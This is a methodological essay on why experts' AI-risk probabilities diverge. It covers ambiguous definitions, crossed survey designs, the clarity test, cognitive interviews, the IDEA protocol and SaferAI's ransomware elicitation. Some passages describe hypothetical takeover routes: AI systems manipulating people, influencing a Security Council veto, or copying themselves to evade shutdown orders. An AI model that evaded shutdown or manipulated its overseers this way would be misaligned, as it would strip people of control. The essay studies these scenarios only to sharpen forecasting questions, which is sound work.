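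Still, the statement "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" is mostly a prediction. Someone can know exactly what an APS system is, agree it would be dangerous, and believe nobody will build one. Field's survey groups that person with someone who has never heard of the idea.

The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Even this link may exist because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety and learn its vocabulary, rather than because learning the term makes people worry. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the field, and they were both more familiar with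 safety terms and much more concerned.

Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading may be too little, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a median of 80 hours and their opinions hardly changed either. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That could be right about many machine-learning researchers, but it doesn't fit the sceptics who did the reading.

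### Gaps that definitions can explain

The table shows how much the same people's answers change when they consider a different event, and compares that with how much different people disagree about the same event. All figures are medians.

| Who answered | Event | Answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | Catastrophe, then extinction, by 2100 | 12% and 3% | 4 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Catastrophe, then extinction, by 2100 | 2.13% and 0.38% | 5.6 |
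| Collaboration's concerned group | Over 60% killed, then existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 32% and 20% | 1.6 |
| Collaboration's sceptics | Over 60% killed, then existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 1% and 0.12% | 8 |
| AI experts, then superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| Concerned group, then sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | 167 |

When two experts' estimates differ by a factor of up to about eight and neither has defined their terms, the difference could easily come from definitions. A factor of two is even easier to explain this way. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave APS systems twice the probability they gave AGI, and Christiano's own figures ranged from 15% to 46% depending on what "doom" covers. If the experts haven't stated a deadline either, definitions can account for far more, since the median sceptic's answers of 0.12% and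 30% differ by a factor of 250.

Once the event and the deadline are fixed, definitions explain little of the remaining divergence. If two people both know that they are estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100, and one says 20% and the other says 0.12%, they disagree about what is likely to happen.

Public figures' estimates are harder to judge because they may not refer to the same event or deadline. Field contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. But when the sceptics in the collaboration considered a very wide set of harms over a thousand years, they still only got to 30%. A definition would have to be extraordinarily wide to move someone from below 1% to 99%, so it's much more likely that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about what AI systems will do.

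Definitions probably explain more of the spread on some of Carlsmith's premises than on others. Different readings of "catastrophe" and "much harder" could change an answer severalfold, but that is far less than the factor of 750 between Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's answers on alignment difficulty.

### A crossed design

A researcher could replace these judgments with a measurement by using a crossed design, in which every expert answers the question under every reading. The experts would first answer the original, ambiguous question. The researcher would then show them a list of precise readings, ask which one they had used, and ask for a probability under each one.

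Take the four experts from the start of this section and suppose they give these answers:

| Expert | Reading she used at first | Lenient answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lenient | 80% | 70% |
| B | Lenient | 60% | 50% |
| C | Strict | 50% | 40% |
| D | Strict | 30% | 20% |

Their original answers were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, with a variance of 500. If all four use the lenient reading, the variance is 325. It is also 325 if all four use the strict one. The share of the original divergence that disappears when everyone uses the same reading is

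1 − 325 ÷ 500 = 35%

The variance formula attributed 80% of the divergence to how the experts read the question. That share was too high because the two more pessimistic experts also happened to read the question leniently, so the formula counted part of their pessimism as an effect of their reading. In the full table, switching readings changes each expert's estimate by only ten points.

The share can also be negative. If the pessimists had used the strict reading and the optimists the lenient one, the original answers would have been 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, with a variance of 200. Using a single reading would increase the variance to 325, because the different readings had offset some of the disagreement.

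Real experts won't all move by the same amount. In general, one can write expert *i*'s answer under reading *j* as

X*ᵢⱼ* = *m* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *cᵢⱼ*

Here *m* is the overall mean, *aᵢ* is how much more pessimistic than average the expert is, and *bⱼ* is how much the reading raises or lowers everyone's answer. The last term, *cᵢⱼ*, allows a reading to affect some experts more than others. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this term can be large. Counting the deaths of over 60% of humanity as well as extinction or collapse raised the sceptics' median eightfold but the concerned group's by only 60%, perhaps because many sceptics think it would be very hard to kill people in remote places. In such cases, the remaining divergence depends on which reading the researcher chooses for everyone, so she should report the result for each.

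A few additions would separate the effect of definitions from framing and noise. The researcher could ask for one of the probabilities in two formats, as AI Impacts did with its dates, and repeat another question some weeks later. If an expert's answer changes as much when a question is repeated as it does between two readings of a term, the difference between readings is weak evidence that definitions matter. The order of the readings should also be random. People who see a wide event and a narrow one together will usually notice that the narrow one can't be more likely, and may adjust an answer they would have kept if they had seen only one.

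The main obstacle to testing every combination of readings in a model like Carlsmith's is the number of premises. If each of the six premises has two readings, the sixth question alone has 64 versions, because it is conditional on the first five, and each expert would have to answer 126 questions in total. A more practical study would choose one or two premises on which experts' answers vary widely, fix the wording of all earlier premises, and test combinations of readings only for the chosen ones.

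Some of the necessary data may already exist. Participants in the tournament and the collaboration gave forecasts for several related events, so a researcher could use their individual answers to see how much each person's estimate changes from one event to another. The researcher would still have to ask which event each person thinks of when somebody just says "AI catastrophe".

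## Clarifying a question before experts answer it

A crossed design shows how much experts' readings affect their estimates, but each expert has to answer the same question several times. It takes less effort to find out how people read a draft question and fix the wording before anyone gives an estimate.

### Finding out what experts mean

Researchers on Modeling Transformative AI Risks, the project that produced the software version of Carlsmith's model, planned to study how experts use the field's vocabulary before asking them for probabilities. They explained why with the term "mesa-optimizer," which roughly means a trained AI system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, possibly not the one its trainers had in mind. Researchers disagree about what exactly qualifies, so if asked whether mesa-optimizers will emerge, they would be answering different questions. People who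 aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers probably couldn't give a useful answer at all. The results would then come mostly from worried people and would probably overstate how likely experts in general think mesa-optimizers are.

The project adapted a method called pile sorting from sociology and anthropology. An interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI and AI safety, and asks her to group them in whatever way helps to explain the terms. She talks as she sorts, and can add cards for missing terms or duplicate a card that fits in two groups. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to her, why she put certain cards together and whether other experts would agree. The project planned to compare the final groupings and interview notes across experts.

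Suppose one expert sorts "AI takeover" into a pile with "war" and "extinction", and another puts it with "lobbying" and "unemployment". They probably have different events in mind, and the interviewer learns this without guessing in advance which term would cause trouble. But experts can make the same pile for different reasons. Two people who put "takeover" next to "disempowerment" may still disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule counts as either. Pile sorting also doesn't produce a deadline or a threshold, so someone still has to write the question.

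When the researchers described the method, they had tested it only among themselves and had found no clear way to summarise the results apart from long qualitative discussions. They don't seem to have published any results from outside experts since. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, instead uses language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into networks of linked probabilities. This takes minutes rather than weeks and can bring out an author's unstated assumptions, though Meyer calls the extraction imperfect. It can't replace the interviews, because Carlsmith's text doesn't show how Thorstad or anyone else understood it.

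In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways, but differed widely on when such a thing would happen and how quickly. This disagreement may be partly about the term and not only about AI research, because speed is part of what "explosion" means. Someone who expects progress to double over a decade and someone who expects it to speed up a thousandfold in a month could discuss an "intelligence explosion" without noticing that they have different events in mind. A question about it therefore needs to specify a rate, as Grace and colleagues did when they asked in their survey about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years.

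### Writing the definition

Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, have a standard check for definitions called the clarity test. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, imagined a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen but won't make judgment calls for the person asking. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. In a 1975 article on eliciting probabilities, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein gave the example of "the price of wheat in 1974", which a clairvoyant couldn't state without knowing details such as the type of wheat, the exchange and the date.

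AI companies' definitions of dangerous hacking ability often fail this test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. A model reaches one of Microsoft's thresholds if it gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low or medium skill, and the clairvoyant would have to ask how much uplift is meaningful. Part of the threshold set by Magic, an AI start-up, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing power and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. As with Carlsmith's trillion dollars, the exact time and money make the definition look more precise than it is. The clairvoyant still can't answer without knowing how large a chance counts as substantial.

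A number also doesn't help if nobody has said how to measure what it applies to. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes a survey of prominent AI safety and governance researchers and contrasts the vague "existential catastrophe" with the more specific "at least 10% reduction in the value of the future". The second phrase specifies how big the loss must be, but the clairvoyant would have to ask how to measure the value of the future, a problem that Carlsmith also left unresolved.

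If a node covers several things, it may be easier to define each one separately, as participants in the 2023 workshop proposed for "advanced capabilities". Jackson and colleagues do something similar with phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. They look separately at how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the automation of attacks, their number and the defences against them. They then propose combining such variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events through conditional probabilities.

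Splitting a node can also show that the order of events matters, which a single estimate for "APS systems" can't do. The workshop participants considered AI systems that gained strategic awareness before they became good at planning. Such systems might try to manipulate people without being much better at it than humans, so people might catch them and be warned. If advanced capabilities came first, a system with little understanding of its own position might still do something extremely dangerous, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon.

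The modeller then has to decide how to combine the parts. Suppose an expert thinks that by some date AI systems have an 80% chance of surpassing the best humans at hacking, a 50% chance at economic manipulation and a 40% chance at propaganda. If any one of these skills is enough for "advanced capability", its probability is at least 80%. If a system needs all three, the probability is at most 40%. These limits hold however closely the three skills are related. Even with perfect measurements of each skill, the estimate for the original node would still depend on which rule the modeller chose.

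### Rewriting the disempowerment node

Carlsmith's fifth premise is a hard case for the clarity test. The table starts with a short version of the premise and revises it in response to the clairvoyant's questions.

| Draft | What the clairvoyant would still ask |
|---|---|
| AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity by 2070. | What do people have to lose to be disempowered? |
| By 2070, people can't switch off an AI system that they want to switch off. | Which people and which system? What if nobody tries? |
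| By 2070, the UN Security Council orders every member state to switch off an AI system that it names, and the system keeps running. | How long does it have to keep running, and on how many computers? |
| The same, but the system is still running on at least a million computers ten years after the order. | Does it count if a government or a criminal gang keeps it running on purpose? Does a modified copy count? |

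The change from the second draft to the third is the most important. The clairvoyant knows what will happen, but not what would have happened if people had acted differently. If nobody ever tries to switch the system off, the clairvoyant can't tell whether anyone could have. The third draft therefore requires an actual order, from a body whose decisions bind nearly every country. The same problem affects Grace and colleagues' definition of a "feasible" task as one that a leading AI lab could get a system to do within a year if it chose to. Most people will understand this definition well enough, but the clairvoyant can be sure whether a task is feasible only if a lab tries.

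The word "permanently" is less of a problem for the clairvoyant, who can see whether people ever regain power. But the people who score the forecasts can't wait that long, so the fourth draft requires only ten years. This makes the event easier to check but also broader, because it now includes cases where people remove the system after ten years.

After answering the last two questions, one gets:

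> By the end of 2059, the UN Security Council will order every member state to switch off an AI system that it names. Exactly ten years after the order, that system, or one made by copying or retraining it, will be running on at least a million computers whose owners have tried to delete it.

The clairvoyant could now count the computers and answer yes or no. The question would still need a short list of rules for borderline cases, such as whether a phone is a computer. But two experts who read it carefully are unlikely to have very different events in mind.

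### Trial runs

The person who wrote a question has trouble noticing how others will misread it, so survey researchers ask a few people to explain how they understand a draft. This method is called cognitive interviewing. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes such interviews for a survey about programming tools. Nine software engineers at Google tested one set of questions and eight tested another. In the first round, they read each question aloud, restated it in their own words, explained how they arrived at their answer and suggested improvements. The researchers removed one question, added another, changed two substantially and rewrote several items and answer scales.

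AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a similar procedure for its surveys of AI researchers. Test respondents take the survey while saying aloud how they interpret the questions and work out their answers, and the organisers then revise the questions. If a test respondent restated the rewritten disempowerment question as "Will AI be more powerful than the UN?", an interviewer would notice the misreading, whereas in an ordinary survey the same person would only enter a number, which might look reasonable.

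*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes about ten of these sessions. The survey's organisers got much richer comments than they would have by email, partly because people forget their objections by the time they finish the survey. The testers were good at finding flaws but not at fixing them. Several times the organisers made a change one tester had suggested, and the next tester asked for the old version back. The most useful testers were also people the organisers wanted as respondents, and there were so few experts to choose from that the organisers had to ration the tests.

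Ten interviews can also miss less common misreadings. If 30% of respondents would misread a question in a certain way, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen testers does so is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only 5% would misread it, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a survey with 2,778 respondents, like AI Impacts' in 2023, 5% is about 140 people. They would barely move a median, but they could move a mean if their answers were extreme enough.

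Some of Grace and colleagues' questions caused trouble despite the testing. They asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if inputs such as funding or researchers' effort had been halved. More people than they expected answered 0% or 100%, which made them suspect that some had misunderstood the question. Testing also led them to think that some respondents might forecast the adoption of AI despite being told not to.

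Organisers may also leave an ambiguity in place deliberately. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" its respondents imagine, and some have mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. The wording about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is broad because the organisers want to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. They also keep nearly all their questions the same from year to year to track changes in opinion. Rewording the question now would make it clearer, but the new answers would be harder to compare with earlier ones.

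*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* calls misreadings "silent" when the organisers don't realise people are answering different questions. It recommends asking more open-ended questions, such as what the main causes of an AI catastrophe would be, or replacing the survey with interviews. An interviewer can check how someone understands a question and improve the wording for the next person. But a commenter with survey experience warned that open-ended questions are tiring and can make people answer the other questions less carefully, and suggested considering a separate study for them. For a field with a few dozen relevant experts, interviews seem better, since they might take no longer overall than perfecting a survey.

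### Leaving the judgment to a later panel

When nobody can write a definition that most experts accept and that requires no judgment calls, an organiser can instead ask for a prediction of what a group of people will say in the future. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, if it ever does.

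The institute's definition of AGI limits the cost and requires a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile. To apply it today, someone would have to list the useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation and find a way to test each one. With a panel vote, the clairvoyant only has to count the votes. The panelists can also consider things that nobody thought of in 2026. A panel vote depends less on one person's opinion than the 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

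But someone still has to interpret the definition eventually, and forecasters now have to predict how that person will do it. For a single forecaster,

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees | no AGI)

where "AGI" means AGI as she reads the definition. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance of AGI before 2100. She expects a majority to agree with 95% probability if AGI exists, but also with 45% probability if it doesn't, because she thinks panelists will be easily impressed. Her answer should be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance but expects a very demanding panel could also answer 80%. Their beliefs about AI are different, but their answers don't show it.

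The panelists may not share a definition when they vote. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the system in question as one that beats "the top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile and omits the cost limit. The institute had also planned to track this panel for only three years, so a forecaster thinking about 2080 presumably has to imagine who would be on it.

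The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, assuming this happens, a median year of 2050. Someone with exactly these two answers gives AGI a 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% chance by 2050, not the 50% that readers could easily assume. Experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption. Linear interpolation between the two dates puts the overall probability at 50% in about 2057. Asking about the date separately means that people who doubt AGI will ever arrive don't have to name a year, but anyone who quotes the year should also quote the 80%.

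Forecasts about a panel are also easy to misreport, as the institute found when it presented predicted votes as probabilities. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* uses a volcano to explain the problem. If the volcano erupts, nearly every volcanologist will say so. Someone who is 51% sure it will erupt and gives the most likely vote should therefore predict that 100% of volcanologists will report an eruption, while someone who is 49% sure should predict 0%. The 2026 question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

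### Clear questions about the wrong event

The rewritten disempowerment question would miss most of the futures that worry Carlsmith. In a covert coup, the AI systems could influence a single permanent member of the Security Council, whose veto would block an order to switch them off. If people gradually handed over power, they might never want to switch the systems off. And if AI systems killed everyone in a few days, the Council might not have time to vote, so the answer would be no even though humanity was extinct.

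The question would also count some events that hardly matter. Ordinary computer viruses can survive for years on poorly maintained machines, and an AI system that spread in the same way might satisfy every part of the question while being only a nuisance. Experts could answer the question consistently, and even accurately, without telling anyone much about the risk of losing control of the future. Carlsmith's warning that too much precision can exclude relevant scenarios also applies here.

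One reply is that the question was badly chosen and somebody should write a better one. That would probably help a little, but other precise questions about disempowerment have gaps too:

| Question | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system survive an order from the Security Council? | Open defiance | Quiet takeovers, and sudden ones that leave no time for an order |
| Do people and organisations run by people own less than 10% of the world's computing power? | Gradual or lawful loss of control | AI systems that rule through human owners |
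| Do most members of a panel of political scientists say that AI systems make the most important decisions? | Takeovers that people notice afterwards | Takeovers that deceive the panel or kill it |

A better reply is to ask several such questions without treating any one as the definition. If one expert gives higher probabilities than another for all three, they probably disagree about how likely people are to lose power. If she gives a higher probability for the first and a lower one for the second, they may be equally worried but expect different kinds of takeover.

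One contributor to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, speaking unofficially, defended its survey in a similar way. No single question can meet every reasonable requirement, the contributor argued, so readers should treat the survey as a portfolio in which most questions are easy to settle and a few broader ones cover what the others leave out. But the portfolio can't grow indefinitely, because extra questions and scenarios take up respondents' time and can make their answers worse.

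The same exchange shows why longer descriptions aren't enough. The slowest of the institute's three scenarios lists many specific abilities. For example, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. The critic thought this was either AGI or close to it. The report's author replied that some people thought the world had already reached it. The institute had specified that the systems must be about as reliable as human professionals and cost no more. But readers still had to decide whether the listed abilities were all the systems could do or only examples, and each added detail gave them something else to interpret.

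A modeller can also ask an expert how far the precise question falls short. Let *Q* be the event in the rewritten question and *D* be disempowerment as the expert herself understands it. Then

P(*D*) = P(*Q*) × P(*D* | *Q*) + P(not *Q*) × P(*D* | not *Q*)

Suppose she gives *Q* a 2% chance, and thinks real disempowerment has a 60% chance if *Q* happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her probability of disempowerment is then 1.2% + 4.9% = 6.1%, and about four fifths of it comes from futures where *Q* doesn't happen. This calculation brings back the vague word that the rewriting removed, so her 6.1% isn't comparable with another expert's figure unless they both say what they mean by *D*. But the modeller can see from it that a forecast of *Q* would leave out most of the risk this expert sees.

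## Finding and repairing different readings once experts have answered

Even careful testing of a question misses some misreadings, and nobody notices them until an expert gives a strange answer. Elicitors can plan for this by asking for every estimate twice, with a discussion in between.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol works this way. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the background material and gives a first estimate, with reasons.
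2. **Discuss.** The experts look at each other's estimates and reasons, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second and final estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, for instance by averaging them.

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and learn something about the group's answers between rounds. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built its risk models around IDEA. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they rely on experts because there is so little data on harm from AI.

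The discussion comes after the first estimates because people rarely notice an ambiguity in a question they had no trouble answering. An expert who wrote 75% and sees that everyone else wrote about 27% has a reason to ask how they read the question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, say the discussion is meant to resolve linguistic ambiguity, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, but not to produce a consensus. An expert who finds that she read the question the same way as everyone else can therefore keep her unusual estimate. However, two experts who both wrote 30% with different events in mind may never discover that they read the question differently.

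### Why answers converge

Discussion and feedback usually seem to improve accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the Delphi method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Anca Hanea and colleagues reported in 2016 that the discussion in IDEA improved accuracy too. But in a 2011 experiment with 144 people, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates made a group's answers less diverse without making the group more accurate.

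These researchers could measure accuracy because their questions had known answers. Nobody can yet check an estimate of disempowerment by 2070, so a modeller sees only that the answers have moved closer together. The experts may have settled on one reading, learned a relevant fact, or not wanted to disagree with the group.

SaferAI's pilot study shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, as one step in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the probability without a model's help at 25%. The experts considered five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in order of difficulty, each time assuming that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give a first estimate,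 five to discuss their estimates and two and a half to revise them. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation.

The published answers to the fourth puzzle come from five experts:

| Group | First estimates | Final estimates | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

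The answers converged within each group, but the gap between the two means grew from about 18 percentage points to 25, so the groups weren't converging on the same answer. Someone who had run only one group could have concluded that the discussion had cleared up the question.

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that real malware development is messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few people know how to use a language model well. This is mostly a disagreement about what can be inferred about real attacks from a puzzle score, though Murray and colleagues call it a divergence in interpretation. Part of it may be a difference in reading, because the participants also asked how good the average criminal group is at using language models, how well the target defends itself, how long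 the attackers have, and whether the model solves the puzzle once or every time. The organisers noticed that various experts were making slightly different assumptions.

One member of group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle. The published table includes a written reason for the first figure but none for the change, so we can't tell whether the expert corrected a misreading, accepted an argument or went along with the others. Organisers could find out more by asking each expert to write a sentence explaining any revision.

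One expert's answer to the first and easiest puzzle looks more like a misreading that the discussion corrected. The expert began at 75%, while the others were between 25% and 35%. Attackers without a model have a 75% probability of failing, so the expert may have estimated failure instead of success. After the discussion, the expert's answer fell to 30%. The same expert's first estimate for the next, harder puzzle was 25.1%, which suggests that the expert had come to understand the question differently and had not just deferred to the group.

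### Strange answers in a larger study

SaferAI then applied the protocol to a whole attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how language models of increasing ability would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, including the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They answered alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

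Three patterns in the answers could be signs of misreading:

| Pattern | What the study says about it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One expert gave a figure three times lower than the stated baseline | The expert seems to have ignored the baseline | The expert gave the increase instead of the new total |
| One expert gave the same figure for every puzzle linked to one factor | It breaks the pattern of harder puzzles leading to higher estimates | The expert thought hacking ability made no difference to that factor |
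| Experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities | Quantities have no upper limit, and some of the uncertainty is probably genuine | Experts counted different things |

Murray and colleagues don't attribute any of these to misunderstanding the question. They come closest with the first, which they say could mean that experts don't use all the information they have. But ignoring a baseline is a different error from misreading the question. An expert who ignored the baseline needs to see it again, while one who gave only the increase over it needs to know that the question asks for a total.

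The identical answers may be sensible. In the discussion, some experts argued that ransom payments depend on a company's policy and what it can afford. Someone who believes this could reasonably estimate the same payment however good the attackers' model is. Estimates that rise steadily with difficulty aren't proof of careful reading, since some participants in the pilot said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder.

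The experts' plausible ranges can also help find misreadings. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when her best guess was further from the group's mean. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. They interpret a low correlation as a possible sign of over- or underconfidence. But an expert who is far from everyone else and very sure of her answer may also be answering a different question, so a facilitator should probably ask her about it first.

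The discussion also revealed an ambiguity that nobody could have found from a single answer. Some experts thought AI would mainly help weaker criminal groups and so raise the average chance of success. Others pointed out that weaker groups may carry out few of the attacks. The effect on the average therefore depends on whether it is taken over groups or over attacks. Suppose two strong groups carry out 80% of attacks and succeed 60% of the time, while eight weak groups carry out the rest and succeed 20% of the time. If AI doubles the weak groups' success rate to 40%, the average over groups rises from 28% to 44%, but the average over attacks rises only from 52% to 56%. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore report different increases, one of 16 percentage points and the other of 4.

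### The MIT-led study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method on a much larger scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. If organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

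MIT Sloan describes the Delphi method as a way to clarify where experts agree and disagree. Written definitions help with this, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines each risk. But its description of a catastrophic outcome covers events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, and an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The financial figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's threshold and lower than his estimate for Hurricane Katrina. An expert who thinks mainly of deaths will probably give lower probabilities than one who thinks of money. One of the 24 risks also includes people being "disempowered" by delegating decisions to AI, which can mean only that they are less able to shape a fulfilling life.

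A further question could show whether the experts really had catastrophes in mind. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing one, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Suppose an expert gives each of the 18 risks a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but gives only 15% to any AI catastrophe by then. If the risks were independent, her first 18 answers would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. She doesn't have to accept that figure, because the risks aren't independent and several overlap. But either she thinks most of these catastrophes would happen together, or she had something milder in mind when she rated the risks one by one.

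### What written reasons reveal

A written reason can show which event an expert was estimating even when the number looks ordinary. In SaferAI's pilot, one expert raised an estimate because the AI model might help attackers move around the company's network. That is a later step in the pilot's risk model, so the expert was apparently estimating more than the question covered. If the modeller also includes this help in the later step, she counts it twice. The expert's first estimate was 42%, well within the range of the others' answers, so the number alone wouldn't have raised suspicion.

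MIT also published some of its experts' reasons. On environmental harm, one expert wrote that data infrastructure and large models "will continue to consume energy and cause resource pressure". This is a good reason to expect continuing harm, but a weak reason to expect $100 billion of damage within five years. The expert may have had better reasons and not written them down, but it would be worth asking whether the expert's probability was for a catastrophe or for the problem persisting.

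The spreadsheet of answers from Carlsmith's reviewers includes, next to the figures, a summary of each reviewer's objections and a link to the full review. It also records the different condition that Soares used, and keeps the computer scientist's figure for catastrophe but marks it as doubtful.

Missing answers appear as "N/A", which doesn't show why a reviewer gave no figure. The reviewer might have rejected the question, found it unclear or run out of time. Modellers should record these reasons separately, because people who reject a question often doubt the assumptions behind it. If a modeller ignores those people, her average comes only from experts who were comfortable with the question.

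### What to do with a doubtful answer

A modeller who suspects that an expert misread the question can keep the answer and flag it, exclude it, convert it into an answer to the intended question, or ask the expert again. The 75% from the pilot shows how much this choice can matter. The table applies each option to the seven published first estimates for the easiest puzzle.

| Treatment | Figure used | Mean of the first estimates |
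|---|---|---|
| Keep and flag | 75% | 35.1% |
| Set aside | None | 28.4% |
| Convert, assuming the expert estimated failure | 25% | 27.9% |
| Ask again, using the expert's revised answer | 30% | 28.6% |

The model seems to add about ten points to the 25% baseline if the modeller keeps the doubtful answer, and about three or four if not. The median is between 27% and 28% in every case, so a modeller who must keep a doubtful answer can make the results less misleading by also reporting the median.

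Keeping the answer and flagging it is the most transparent choice, but the flag is easily lost when someone copies the figure into a model. Excluding the answer avoids this but can remove real dissent. Modellers tend to look for misreadings among extreme answers, so they are more likely to discard the answer of a sceptic who understood the question than that of a moderate who didn't. This makes the experts as a group seem to agree more than they do. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses only after conversations confirmed that those experts had misinterpreted the question, which is much safer than guessing from the numbers.

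Converting an answer keeps the expert in the sample but adds the modeller's own beliefs to the data. If the expert really estimated the chance of failure, the modeller can simply subtract 75% from 100%. But if an expert gave a probability for AGI when the question was about APS systems, the modeller would need to know how likely the expert thinks each is without the other. If the modeller uses her own estimates instead, the converted answer will tend to agree with her.

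Asking experts again is usually best, but it biases the results if the modeller asks only those with unusual answers. They may take the follow-up as a hint and move towards the middle, while experts who misread the question but gave an ordinary answer are not corrected. The modeller can reduce this bias by asking everyone to restate the question in their own words, without telling them whose answer looked odd. Someone else could also read the experts' reasons with the numbers hidden and decide which answers to query.

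### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

Sometimes two experts have explained their answers and still can't tell whether they disagree. In his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test in which the two sides stop using the contested word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about a restated claim, and that disagreement is part of the original dispute, the dispute wasn't only about the word. If they can't find such a claim, it was probably verbal.

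Suppose Ana says there is a 40% chance that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, and Ben says 5%. A moderator asks them to explain what they mean without using "disempower", or "control" and "takeover", which would cause the same trouble. Ana says she means that governments and large companies will follow AI advice on nearly every important decision and never go back. Ben says he means that AI systems will keep running after governments order them shut down, and nobody will be able to stop them. The moderator then asks both of them for the probability of each event.

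If Ana and Ben both give 40% for Ana's event and 5% for Ben's, their dispute was verbal. They agree on how likely each event is but used the same word for different events.

But suppose they both give 40% for Ana's event, while for Ben's event Ana gives 30% and Ben gives 5%. The original gap of 35 points disappears on Ana's reading, but a real disagreement of 25 points remains on Ben's. Ana expects the systems to copy themselves to computers that no government can reach, and Ben expects data centre operators to be able to cut the power. Evidence about whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid deletion would help to settle this disagreement, though it would have been irrelevant to a dispute about Ana's event.

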